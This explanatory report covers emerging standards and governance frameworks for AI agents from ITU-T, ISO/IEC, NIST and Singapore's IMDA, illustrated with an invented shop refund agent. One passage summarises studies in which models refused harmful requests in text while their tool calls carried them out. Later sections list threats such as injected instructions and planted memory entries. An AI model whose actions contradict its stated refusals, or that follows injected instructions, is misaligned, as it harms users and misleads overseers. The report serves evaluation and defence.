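# Measuring and governing AI agents: the indicators, test methods and frameworks that standards bodies and governments are writing

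## What an AI agent is and how a standard for one is made

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal, usually by calling tools or other software. An agent working for a shop, for example, could look up a customer's order and issue a refund, rather than just explain the returns policy as a chatbot would. Standards bodies and governments have begun to write methods for measuring agents and requirements for the people who run them, but most of these documents are recent and unfinished. In *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a formal letter to other standards bodies, the security group of the International Telecommunication Union (the United Nations agency for telecommunications) counted 25 texts on agents in its work programme. It had started 17 of them at a single meeting in June 2026.

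The same letter gives the group's working definition of an agent, "an autonomous software entity that interprets goals, formulates intent, and executes actions". It adds that an agent acts on behalf of users, often by calling external tools, programming interfaces or other agents, and that a model, typically a large language model, drives its behaviour. The group took the wording from the founding document of a new committee whose job includes settling terminology, so it may change. *IG1274M AI Agent v1.0.0*, from the telecoms industry association TM Forum, describes an agent more broadly, as intelligent software that perceives its environment and acts to achieve specific goals. It requires neither tools nor a user whom the agent represents. ITU's definition is more useful to someone testing an agent because it identifies what needs testing, namely the actions an agent takes through tools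 on someone else's behalf.

### One refund, step by step

In an invented example, a shop's customer-service agent can read orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in order 1182 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Her message goes first to the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and so makes it an agent. The scaffold combines her message with the shop's refund policy, the earlier conversation and a description of the agent's two tools, and sends it all to the model as one text.

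The model can only output more text. Here it outputs a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format containing the name of the order-lookup tool and the number 1182. The scaffold recognises the format, checks that the agent has permission to open this customer's orders, and runs the lookup. The order database returns a record of a £40 kettle, delivered six days ago, with no earlier refund. The scaffold adds that record to the text and runs the model again, and this time the model outputs a call to refund £40. The shop lets the agent refund up to £100 and sends anything larger to a member of staff, so the payment system accepts the call and moves the money. The scaffold then runs the model one last time to write the customer a reply.

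The payment system enforces the £100 permission outside the model, so it rejects larger refunds whatever the model produces. The shop could also put "never refund more than £100" into the instructions, but a model sometimes fails to follow them. Permissions also matter more for some tools than for others. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, the agent has 15 tools. *CAST* (2026) counts 7 that write to the shop's records and 8 that do not. The refund agent has one tool of each kind.

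ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, divides what an agent does into four functions: perception and cognition, planning, memory, and execution. Its standard F.748.46, *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025), covers them in separate clauses. A draft listed by ITU on the security of agent data uses nearly the same division, with "action" in place of "execution", and adds the outside environment and other agents as further sources of threats.

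The refund agent uses perception and cognition to read the customer's message and any photo of the kettle, find the order number, and recognize a complaint that the policy covers. It uses planning to put the lookup before the refund. Its memory holds the order number and a record that the refund has been sent, so a second message from the customer does not trigger a second payment. Its actions are the tool calls.

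The model does most of the perceiving and planning, the scaffold does much of the remembering, and an action needs the model, scaffold and tool together, so these four functions do not match four separate pieces of software. A poor memory score may come from a scaffold that drops old messages, which a better model will not fix. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on customer records, tests the whole system because the same model can behave differently with other tools or other rules for routing requests.

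### Why scoring answers does not measure actions

Tests of chatbots score what the model writes. In the refund agent, the model writes replies to the customer and tool calls to the scaffold, and only the tool calls move money. The two can conflict, for example when the model tells the customer that her claim falls outside the policy but issues a tool call that pays it, or when it promises a refund but never issues the call. Someone who grades only the replies would misjudge both cases.

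*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena, 2026) tested six models and found cases in every one where the model's text refused a harmful request while its tool call carried it out. Even when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. That figure is a count, not a rate, so it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in practice. Changing the prompt's wording moved the share of safe tool calls by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57 in the most affected.

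*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reached a similar result with 2,304 prompts and five models. The gap between refusals in chat and behaviour with tools was at most 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat, and the typical gap will be smaller. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind a chat refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly because the model then made no call rather than a safe one. A weakened refusal signal therefore explains only part of the problem, and developers can't assume that strengthening refusals in chat will also make tool calls safer.

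The usual remedy is to grade what changed in the world. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), τ-bench compares the database at the end of a conversation with the state that correct handling would have left, which removes any argument about wording. For the kettle, the records should show exactly one new refund, of £40, against order 1182, and no other change. This check would miss an agent that also opened three other customers' orders, because opening them doesn't change the records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* addresses this by checking the sequence of calls and compliance with policy, as well as the outcome and whether the agent is practical to operate. It counts a task as a success only if all the checks that apply to it pass.

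### Indicators, test methods, requirements and frameworks

Texts on agents mix four kinds of content that an evaluator has to distinguish. An indicator is a named property to measure or rate. One indicator for the refund agent is the share of valid refund requests that it completes correctly. A test method is the procedure that produces the indicator's value. For this indicator, an evaluator could give the agent 200 scripted requests in an isolated copy of the shop's systems, compare each final database with the correct one, and divide the number of matches by 200.

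A requirement is a rule that the agent or its operator must follow to conform to a standard, for instance that the agent must not pay out more than £100 without staff approval. A governance framework assigns responsibility for the agent, including who at the shop sets the £100 limit and who may raise it, who orders a retest when the vendor changes the model, and who answers to the customer after a wrong payment.

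An indicator, a test method, a requirement and a framework can each exist without the others. A score of 95% on a test with 200 scripted customers means little unless the reader knows whether those customers were polite and clear or were trying to cheat. Even if the method is sound, nobody can say whether the agent passed until a requirement sets a pass mark. A shop can also have a complete framework, with a named owner and signed approvals, for an agent that nobody has tested.

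F.748.46 contains both requirements and evaluation methods, but its formulas for common indicators are in an appendix. ITU classes appendices as non-normative, so conformity does not depend on them. Two vendors could therefore seemingly both conform and still calculate their scores differently.

### From proposal to approved standard

ITU-T's standards are called Recommendations. Study groups made up of governments (Member States) and companies or other organisations (Sector Members) write them. A Recommendation begins as a written proposal. In June 2026, for example, the Chinese state research institute CAICT proposed a standard for testing an agent's memory (*Proposed new work item on technical requirements and evaluation methods*, 2026).

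If the study group agrees to a proposal, it becomes a work item, a text that the body has agreed to write but has not yet approved. Acceptance is easy to get. According to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of the June meeting, Study Group 17, the security group, accepted 71 of 78 proposed items and discontinued two older ones. Editors then draft and revise the text from meeting to meeting until the group judges it mature.

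A draft Recommendation then goes through one of two approval processes. ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2025) reserve the traditional approval process for texts that have policy or regulatory implications or whose scope is in doubt. All other texts go through the alternative approval process, unless the study group agrees by consensus to switch. Recommendations have the same status under either process.

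On the traditional route, the study group first "determines" the text, meaning it declares the text ready. The head of the ITU-T secretariat then gives members at least three months' notice of the deciding meeting and asks Member States whether the group may consider approving the text there. The group may do so if at least 70% of those who reply are in favour, or if nobody replies. At the meeting, the decision must be unopposed, so a single government can block it, although a delegation may record a reservation instead.

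Governments sometimes withhold approval. In June 2026, Study Group 17 approved ten texts by this route and failed to approve one, on digital watermarking. The route is also slow. The group determined X.2211, a set of security requirements for AI systems in general, on 10 June 2026. ITU still listed it as awaiting approval in early December, and the group's next full meeting opens on 20 January 2027.

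In the alternative process, Sector Members, which include companies, take full part alongside Member States, while in the traditional process Member States have the final decision (ITU, 2022). The study group gives "consent" to the text, and a four-week last call for comments follows. If nobody reports anything beyond typing errors, the text is approved. Otherwise, experts resolve the comments and open a three-week additional review. If objections remain, the text goes to a study group meeting, where the group seeks unanimity but can approve the text if no more than one Member State present objects (ITU, 2023). The alternative process takes two months on average and at least five weeks, according to ITU's *Standards approval*.

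F.748.46 went through this process. ITU records consent on 24 January 2025 and approval on 16 March, 51 days later. According to ITU's *About AAP*, its status code means that the text was approved as it stood in the last call, so the comment period changed nothing in it. The supporting members that ITU names are a Chinese ministry, a Chinese research institute and China Telecom. Approval in seven weeks without changes is little evidence of outside scrutiny, though none of this makes the content weak. Security standards for agents will generally get a longer review, because the part of Study Group 17 that handles AI security uses the traditional process by default.

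A study group can also publish technical reports, which are separate from Recommendations. Under ITU's draft rules for such texts (ITU, 2018), a technical report is informative, needs only the study group's agreement, and carries a notice that it contains no mandatory provisions. Study Group 17's planned text on security evaluation methods for agents has the prefix XSTR, which marks technical reports. Evaluators will therefore be able to use its methods, but it will contain no requirements for vendors to meet. The prefix is a better guide to a text's status than the group's description, because the group calls the content of two other XSTR items "normative", which a technical report cannot be.

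The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write many information technology standards together, follow a similar process but use different names for its stages. The stages below come from ISO/IEC, and the ballot periods come from ISO's *stage codes*.

| Step | ITU-T | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Proposal from a member | Preliminary and proposal stages |
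| Drafting | Work item under a study group | Preparatory and committee stages, with a committee draft |
| Wide consultation | Consultation of Member States, or last call | Enquiry stage: 12-week ballot on the draft International Standard |
| Final decision | Study group meeting, or a last call or additional review without substantive comments | Approval stage: 8-week ballot on the final draft |

ISO decides by vote, so a draft can pass over the objections of a determined minority, whereas ITU-T looks for the absence of opposition. According to ISO, a draft passes the enquiry ballot if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. ISO says the whole project follows an 18-, 24- or 36-month track, so one that starts in December 2026 on the shortest track would finish in June 2028.

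### When a voluntary standard binds

ITU says its Recommendations, even once approved, are not mandatory until national laws adopt them. The treaty on international telecommunications comes closest to an exception. In that treaty, ITU members agreed that authorised operators should follow the relevant Recommendations as far as practicable, but that the Recommendations do not have the same legal status as the treaty. This provision covers telecoms operators, so it would not apply to a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds.

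For the shop, a standard becomes binding when a law, regulator or contract refers to it. If the shop's contract requires the vendor's agent to conform to a named edition of a standard, the vendor is in breach if the agent falls short, even if no statute mentions the standard. The parties can adopt a technical report in the same way, but they would have to write the pass marks themselves.

Many ITU Recommendations are followed even where no law or contract requires it. ITU attributes this to their quality and to their role in letting networks connect with one another, since an operator that ignores them risks cutting itself off. The same pressure may work for standards on how agents exchange messages. It is much weaker for test methods, because an untested agent can still operate, so standards for measuring agents will have to rely mostly on laws and contracts to secure compliance.

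## Finding which standards and government frameworks apply

A standard for a shop's refund agent is enforceable only if a contract or law names it. As of December 2026, the shop has few standards to choose from. ITU has approved at least two Recommendations on AI agents, and Singapore has published a governance framework for them. Most other agent texts at ITU, ISO and IEC are drafts or proposals. Many of ITU's drafts are technical reports, which will contain no requirements even when finished.

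### Texts in force

In March 2025, ITU approved F.748.46, which sets out requirements and evaluation methods for agents. ITU's stated aims in the summary are to help companies and users understand agents and build products "faster and more accurately", and to promote the healthy development of the industry. ITU does not mention safety or security in the summary, so a buyer who wants assurance about resistance to attacks should read the clauses before relying on the standard for that.

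F.748.93, *Framework and Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability*, followed on 29 August 2026, according to the August edition of ISO's *New work items* (2026), a monthly list covering ISO, IEC and ITU. F.748.93 concerns agents that work with other agents. ITU's catalogue page *AI Agents* describes a common format for tasks and messages that lets agents from different makers find tasks and communicate about them.

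| Body | Text | What it covers | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T | F.748.46 | Requirements for agents and methods of evaluating them | Approved 16 March 2025 | Voluntary |
| ITU-T | F.748.93 | Exchange of tasks and messages between agents | Approved 29 August 2026 | Voluntary |
| ITU-T | YSTR.ACN | Communication networks for agents on 5G and later mobile networks | Agreed 2 July 2026 | Informative, with no requirements |
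| Singapore | Governance framework for agents | Limits on an agent and responsibility for it | Published | Voluntary |

Readers can easily mistake a draft for an approved standard. ITU puts "(2025)" after all seven texts in its catalogue of agent standards, including the interoperability text, which it did not approve until August 2026. A final number does not prove approval either, because X.2211 has one and is still waiting for approval. The safest check is ITU's own record for the text, which gives the approval date if there is one.

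### Drafts and proposals

The documents below are the drafts most likely to matter to someone evaluating an agent, plus the two proposals on agents in ISO's and IEC's lists for July and August 2026.

| Body | Text | What it covers | Status | Next date to check | Force when finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | X.2211 (was X.sr-AI) | Security requirements for AI systems in general | Determined 10 June 2026 | Meeting of 20–29 January 2027 | Voluntary |
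| ITU-T Study Group 17 | X.S-AIA | Security requirements and guidelines for agents | Work item from before June 2026 | Same meeting | Voluntary |
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | XSTR.sem-AIA | Methods of evaluating agents' security | Work item from before June 2026 | Same meeting | Informative |
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | X.aaia-sec | Security framework for autonomous agents | Work item since June 2026 | Same meeting | Voluntary |
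| ITU-T Study Group 17 | X.S-AIAI | Security when an agent calls tools or other agents | Work item since June 2026 | Same meeting | Voluntary |
| ITU-T | Y.EI-AIS | Measuring what agents can do | Draft | ITU's work programme | Voluntary |
| ITU-T | F.RF-CSAIA | Customer-service agents | Listed under a provisional name | ITU's work programme | Voluntary |
| ISO/TC 307 | 26983 | Governance of "agent trustworthiness" in distributed ledgers | Proposal; ballot opened 7 August 2026 | Ballot result, due after 30 October 2026 | Voluntary |
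| IEC TC 65 | 65/1239 | Uses of agents in industrial automation | Proposal; ballot closed 23 October 2026 | Ballot result | Voluntary |

The title of the ISO/TC 307 proposal does not make clear whether its "agents" are AI agents. The committee works on distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind blockchains, where an agent could also be a person or an ordinary program. The IEC proposal is similarly unclear, because engineers used "agent" for factory control software long before language models existed.

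ITU's work programme gives each draft an estimated date. For a Recommendation, this is the month when the study group expects to determine or consent to the text, and approval comes later. According to the July edition of ISO's *New work items* (2026), ITU approved five new Recommendations that month by the traditional process, about nine months after their estimated date of October 2025. F.748.93, which went through the faster alternative process, had an estimated date of July 2026 and was approved at the end of August.

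The estimates can also be wrong by a wide margin. ITU agreed the report on agent communication networks in July 2026, a year before the expected date ISO lists for it. A contract should therefore never depend on a draft arriving in a particular month. A security draft on the traditional route also needs the three months' notice before approval, so if Study Group 17 first determined one at its January 2027 meeting, it could not approve it before late April.

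### What Study Group 17's 25 items contain

Study Group 17, ITU's security group, is responsible for most of the agent drafts above. Of its 25 agent items, 8 were in development before its June 2026 meeting and 17 began there. The group gave no agent-specific text its approval, consent or agreement at that meeting. Its only formal step in this area was to determine X.2211, which applies to AI systems generally.

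ITU's programme is less relevant to evaluators than its total of 25 items suggests. The count includes X.2211 and a design method for secure systems of any kind. It also includes a guide to using several agents to search software for flaws, in which the agents test other software rather than being tested themselves. Ten of the 25 items are technical reports, marked by the prefix XSTR, and the other 15 could become Recommendations with requirements. Only XSTR.sem-AIA has a title about evaluating agents, and it is one of the ten reports.

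An ITU study group divides its work among standing teams called Questions. Fifteen of the items belong to Question 16, which Study Group 17 created in April 2026 for the security of AI and agents. Six more, all on identity, belong to Question 10, and the remaining four are spread across three other Questions.

Several of the new items are directly relevant to the refund agent, even though their titles sound remote from a shop. X.S-AIAI covers how an agent calls a tool, which is how the refund agent moves money. X.sr-AIapi covers the programming interfaces through which software reaches an AI service. ITU plans for it to include logging, protection against abuse, and controls on which capabilities a caller may use and in what combination. For the shop, a rule about combinations could matter more than a rule about single calls, because changing a customer's bank details and issuing a refund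 may each be harmless, but doing one right after the other is a common pattern in fraud.

XSTR.stv-OC is narrower and covers only one agent framework, OpenClaw. Its planned list of threats includes malicious instructions in material the agent reads, misuse of tools, false entries planted in memory, and leaks between users' sessions. The list would probably apply to other frameworks, but the severity of each threat would not carry over, because it depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

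Other items are for settings that have little to do with retail, such as public health services, cloud platforms that coordinate many agents, and mobile networks that use agents as a defence.

Some of this work may duplicate that of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. In June 2026, ITU asked the IETF to produce a table by 31 August matching the IETF's work to the 25 items, and proposed that the two start by seeking a common approach to agent identity. Until they agree on one, a buyer who writes one body's identity rules into a long contract may find that its vendor's other customers use different rules.

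### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the US government's main programme on agent standards on 17 February 2026, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST explained that it started the programme because, if people cannot rely on agents, and agents cannot work with one another or with outside data, the market may fragment and few people will use them.

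NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three pillars. The first is support for industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, then writes voluntary guidelines for industry to use. It also works with other agencies to maintain US leadership on agents in international standards bodies.

Under the second pillar, NIST looks for obstacles to shared protocols, the formats and rules that let agents exchange messages with each other and with other software. The National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects in this area.

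The third pillar is research. NIST studies how an agent can prove its identity to people and to other agents. It also develops security evaluations, partly to inform protocol design and partly for what NIST calls "consumer comparison". An evaluator like the shop has the most to gain from the comparison work, because no ITU text yet offers a public test of several vendors' agents under the same conditions.

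The shop needs an agent that performs its tasks correctly, but NIST did not list task performance as a goal under the pillars. NIST cites confidence in agents' reliability as a motive for the initiative, but the only research subjects it names are security and identity. A secure, correctly identified agent can still refund the wrong order. Industry-led standards under the first pillar could cover task performance.

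When the initiative launched, NIST was mostly still gathering input. It had a request for information on agent security open until 9 March and a concept paper on agent identity and authorization open for comment until 2 April. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors, and promised research, guidelines and other products "in the months ahead". Any guidelines will be voluntary, like ITU Recommendations, until a contract or regulator requires them. US buyers should check the initiative's page for new guidelines before choosing a test method.

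### Where ISO and IEC stand

ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. In ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee reported 40 published texts and 61 active projects, 17 of them added within the year. Agents appear in the plan mainly as future work. The working group on data had a 12-month goal on data management for agents, particularly managing their context, the information available to an agent when it acts. The working group on applications had a 36-month goal of identifying possible projects on agents and on teams of people and machines.

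By June 2026 these goals had not led to any published text or project with "agents" in its title, according to ISO's list of SC 42's work that month. The committee's only proposal in the July and August lists of new work was a framework for describing an AI system that is to undergo conformity assessment, a formal check that a product or organisation meets a standard.

Work on agents could still be at an earlier stage. The business plan mentions a preliminary project on language processing that is missing from ISO's June list, which suggests that the list omits preliminary work. SC 42 has also begun second amendments to its AI terminology standard and its framework for machine-learning systems, but their titles don't give the subject. The first amendments to both, still in draft in June 2026, cover generative AI. Agents would be a natural next topic, though this is a guess.

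Meanwhile, an evaluator can use SC 42's general standards, most of which apply to agents because agents are AI systems. SC 42 has published a standard for managing AI within an organisation, another for assessing an AI system's impact on people, and a text on the controllability of automated AI systems. Two more, one on human oversight and one on the logs that an AI system keeps, were at the approval stage in June 2026. The final ballot takes eight weeks, so both may already have been published. The shop could use both, because its staff oversee the agent by approving refunds above £100, and a log of tool calls is the only way to reconstruct a disputed payment.

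SC 42's work on testing is less advanced. In June, two projects were still at the preparatory stage: one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and one on assessing generative AI systems that take in and produce text. The second may suit chatbots better than agents, because its title covers text but not tool calls.

### Who writes the drafts

Anyone can look up which members support each item in ITU's work programme. The listed supporters of F.748.46 are all Chinese, as is the institute that proposed the standard on testing an agent's memory.

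SC 42's leadership is more mixed. According to the ISO/IEC JTC 1 plan, the chair and the committee manager come from the United States. Of the 11 people who lead its working groups on SC 42's side, three represent Ireland and two Japan, while China, France, Italy, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States have one each. The committee has 49 participating countries and 26 observers, and about a third of its members are developing countries. These figures don't show who writes the most text, and SC 42 lists no agent project, so it has no agent draft to attribute to anyone.

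Drafters arguably shape the standards, most clearly through their choice of subjects. Study Group 17 accepts most of what its members propose, but a subject that no member proposes gets no standard, even if many shops need one. Its members come largely from telecoms, so its programme has items on agents in mobile networks and on "telco-grade" identity but nothing on retail or payments.

Drafters may also influence what a standard measures, because whoever writes the first version picks the indicators. A company will tend to pick those on which its own products do well, or those it already measures. F.748.46 did not change during its final comment period, so the approved standard contains whatever choices its drafters had made by then. Nothing suggests that they chose indicators to favour anyone. Still, governments act as though influence over drafting is valuable. NIST says that its initiative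 aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and its plan includes leadership in international bodies.

The defence of the system is that other members can correct a biased draft by commenting on it, blocking it or, at ISO, voting it down. Outsiders also have some access. ITU opened the meetings of its new focus group on trust and identity for agents to everyone, free of charge, and the chair of Study Group 17 can issue guest passes for otherwise closed meetings.

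These safeguards work only if somebody with different interests reads the draft, and there are signs that this may not always happen. ISO counts 101 texts, including corrections and amendments, that ITU-T approved or agreed in August 2026 alone. One of them was F.748.93, a standard for letting agents pass tasks to each other. It has obvious security consequences, but the only groups listed as coordinating on it were two other ITU study groups, neither of them the security group. By contrast, the report on agent communication networks listed the security group and two outside bodies. SC 42 also has a problem with attendance, and names "call fatigue" among the difficulties of its growth.

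ITU restricts Study Group 17's meeting papers to people with a member account, so a small company cannot easily read a draft or object to it. Comment periods are also short, and the people most affected by an agent's mistakes, such as a shop's customers, are not represented.

The procedures probably do more to correct drafts on the traditional route, where governments must be consulted, than on the faster alternative route. On either route, the drafters' nationality is a poor guide to quality. An evaluator learns more from whether organisations with competing interests supported the text, whether other bodies coordinated on it, and whether it changed in response to comments. For F.748.46, the answers to the first and third questions seem to be no. If all three answers are no, the shop should check the text's indicators against its own needs before adopting them.

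### Choosing texts for the refund agent

The following procedure should let an evaluator narrow a long list of texts to the few worth using. Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a vendor and runs it on the shop's own website.

1. Find out what already binds. List the laws, regulators' rules and contracts that cover the agent, and note any standard they name, with its edition. For the shop these include consumer and payment law and, if it sells in the EU, possibly the AI Act. The contract with the vendor is the one item on the list that the shop can write for itself.

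2. Describe the agent in the terms that standards use for their scope. The refund agent reads orders and customers' messages, can pay out up to £100, uses a model from an outside supplier and works with no other agents. This description rules out F.748.93 and the report on communication networks, since both concern agents that communicate with each other. It also rules out the drafts on smartphones, health services and mobile networks. If the vendor later adds a second agent to arrange returns with the courier, F.748.93 comes back in.

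3. Check the status of each remaining text on the day of the decision. F.748.46 and Singapore's framework are available now. The closest match by subject is F.RF-CSAIA, which ITU describes as covering customer service from advice before a sale to problems after it, including the interfaces to outside applications. ITU lists it under a provisional name, and it was not among the approvals of July or August 2026, so the shop should look up its record again before treating it as a standard. It also sets out an architecture, which may help the shop question the vendor but is no substitute for a test.

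4. Sort what the available texts contain into indicators, test methods, requirements and governance, and look for gaps. F.748.46 offers methods for measuring the agent's abilities. Singapore's framework helps the shop to set limits and assign responsibility, and SC 42's management standard can support the same work across the whole organisation. Nothing approved by ITU or SC 42 provides an agent-specific security test, because XSTR.sem-AIA is unfinished and SC 42's red-teaming project is at an early stage. For a program that reads strangers' messages and pays out money, this is the most serious gap.

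5. Fill the gaps in the contract. The shop can require conformity to the March 2025 edition of F.748.46, but it should name the formulas to be used, since those in the appendix are not binding by default. It should then add its own requirements, including the £100 limit, a named method for testing resistance to attack, a pass mark and a new test whenever the vendor changes the model. It can borrow topics from the scopes of X.S-AIA and X.S-AIAI as a checklist. It should not promise or demand conformity to either draft, because the text can change until approval.

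6. Search beyond ITU and ISO where the market calls for it. The European bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, the engineers' association IEEE and national standards bodies keep their own catalogues, and NIST's initiative has a page of its own. A shop that sells only in Britain can keep this search short, whereas a vendor with customers in the EU, the United States and China cannot.

7. Set a date to repeat the search. Study Group 17 has a short online meeting on 9 December 2026 and its next full one ends on 29 January 2027, so early February is a sensible time to look again. The contract should let the shop adopt a newly approved security standard at that point without renegotiating the price of every test.

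## Setting the agent's limits and assigning responsibility

The shop can use Singapore's governance framework to decide what the refund agent may do and who answers for it. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced the framework on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that wrote it, published version 1.5 in May, after more than 60 companies commented.

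IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions: assessing and bounding the risks, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. An organisation can work through them in that order and return to the start when something unexpected happens. The framework contains no pass marks, and IMDA words most of its advice as things organisations "should consider", so an organisation could follow all of it and still choose a bad limit.

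The framework may soon change again, so a contract that cites it should name the version. Singapore's government is reviewing how to strengthen its guidelines for agents, and its financial regulator plans to consult on further guidance in 2027 (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

### Weighing the risk

The organisation first decides whether an agent suits the task, since a fixed program is sometimes better. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on the domain's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, access to outside systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and how easily someone can undo them. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, exposure to outside systems, and whether another company supplies the agent. Outside systems appear in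 both lists because an agent can leak data to them and can also pick up an attacker's instructions from them.

To illustrate differences in severity, IMDA contrasts an agent that carries out financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. The refund agent is the first kind. One mistake costs the shop at most £100, but the same fault can recur in hundreds of conversations before anyone notices.

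Reversibility depends on the mistake as well as the tool. If the agent wrongly pays a refund, the shop can ask for the money back, but the customer may refuse. If the agent wrongly denies a refund, staff can pay it the next day. The shop should rate these two errors separately, even though both involve the refund tool.

The agent also reads names, addresses and orders. IMDA considers access to such data riskier when an agent has lasting memory, because the agent can store the data across sessions. The shop could delete the agent's memory after each conversation and keep refund records in the order database.

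IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to reach its goal, from its "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. The refund agent has a small action-space of two tools. The shop can also reduce the agent's autonomy by building a fixed sequence into the scaffold, so that a lookup and a policy check must come before any refund.

IMDA doesn't assign weights to these factors or explain how to combine them, so two careful assessors could rate the same agent differently. Dayos, an automation company whose case study IMDA added in version 1.5, used a simpler method for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

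- The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The user confirms each fix, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software.

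The method is easy to copy because it rates individual requests rather than the agent as a whole. Its weak point is judging whether a request is reversible. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if an agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will not recover any data the impostor has already copied. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rates, so it shows how to sort tasks but not whether the sorting is safe.

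The shop's record of this stage should list each type of request, its ratings, the reasons for them and the person who decided. It should also show where untrusted material can go, as IMDA recommends. In the refund agent, a customer's message goes to the model, whose output can trigger a payment. Some risk will remain after the shop sets limits, and IMDA leaves the organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

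Organisations have less freedom over personal data in Europe. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on AI agents and data protection, and its British and Spanish counterparts have also commented on agents, according to *Agentic AI* on the legal blog Inside Global Tech. These regulators start from binding law, whereas IMDA treats access to personal data as one risk factor among several. Under EU law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and must use no more than its purpose requires. A shop with French customers must therefore justify each field the agent reads and cannot just accept the remaining risk. To process a refund, the agent needs the order and payment status, but probably not the customer's date of birth.

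### Choosing limits that hold

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires, making it follow set procedures, and preparing a way to take it offline. It prefers limits enforced by ordinary software to instructions in a prompt. The shop's £100 limit is an example of a limit enforced by software.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company, set a different kind of limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum for the whole bank transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, only reference codes, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

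The shop should apply the refund agent's £100 limit to all refunds on an order combined, and send anything above it to staff. If the limit applied only to each refund, a customer could claim £90 three times on a £270 order.

A daily ceiling protects the shop against a fault that affects many orders. Suppose the payment system can process 10 refunds a minute and staff take 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. The most the shop could lose is 10 × 15 × £100, or £15,000. If the agent normally pays 60 refunds a day averaging £35, or £2,100 in total, a ceiling of £4,000 leaves room for busy days and cuts the maximum loss by nearly three-quarters. As Terminal 3's example shows, a payment to the wrong person can still fit under the ceiling, so the shop should allow automatic refunds only to the original payment method.

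IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A supervisor who may approve refunds of up to £250 could not let the agent refund £300. The shop should record each limit, who set it and who may change it.

### Naming the people responsible

The organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does, even if a vendor built it. IMDA suggests that the organisation's leaders decide the permitted uses and the overall approach to risk, while product teams build, test and monitor the agent. Security staff would set protections and look for weaknesses, and users would follow the rules and report faults. The accounting firm PwC applied a similar division to a system that drafts reports in Singapore. One team designs and maintains the system, and a separate "use case owner" is accountable for its responsible use and for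 ensuring human oversight.

In the shop, the head of customer service could own the refund agent and the finance manager could set the ceilings. The vendor maintains the agent but may not raise a limit. The duty supervisor may stop the agent without permission, because having to get it would lengthen the 15 minutes in the calculation above. A small shop may give several of these roles to one person, but whoever benefits from faster refunds should not be the only one who can raise the ceiling.

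The contract must cover what the shop cannot control itself. IMDA advises organisations to agree on terms for security, performance and data protection with the vendor, and to ask for features such as logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide them, the shop should choose another product or give the agent less to do. IMDA does not say how the two companies should share the cost of a wrong payment, so the contract must set out the split.

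Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is building an internal register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). The shop's register could be a single page listing the owner, a deputy, their phone numbers and who may change what.

### Deciding which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and suggests that users may also set their own thresholds. It gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, so a literal reading would require staff to approve all 60 of the shop's daily refunds. Elsewhere, IMDA describes a looser arrangement in which a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. The shop's £100 threshold follows that model, but IMDA offers no method for choosing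 the amount.

An amount is also not enough to identify every risky refund. The shop should require approval when:

- refunds on one order would exceed £100 in total;
- the customer wants the money sent to a different card or account;
- the order has already had a refund;
- the customer has had an unusual number of refunds, such as three in a month.

IMDA advises keeping each request short and making the risk clear. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

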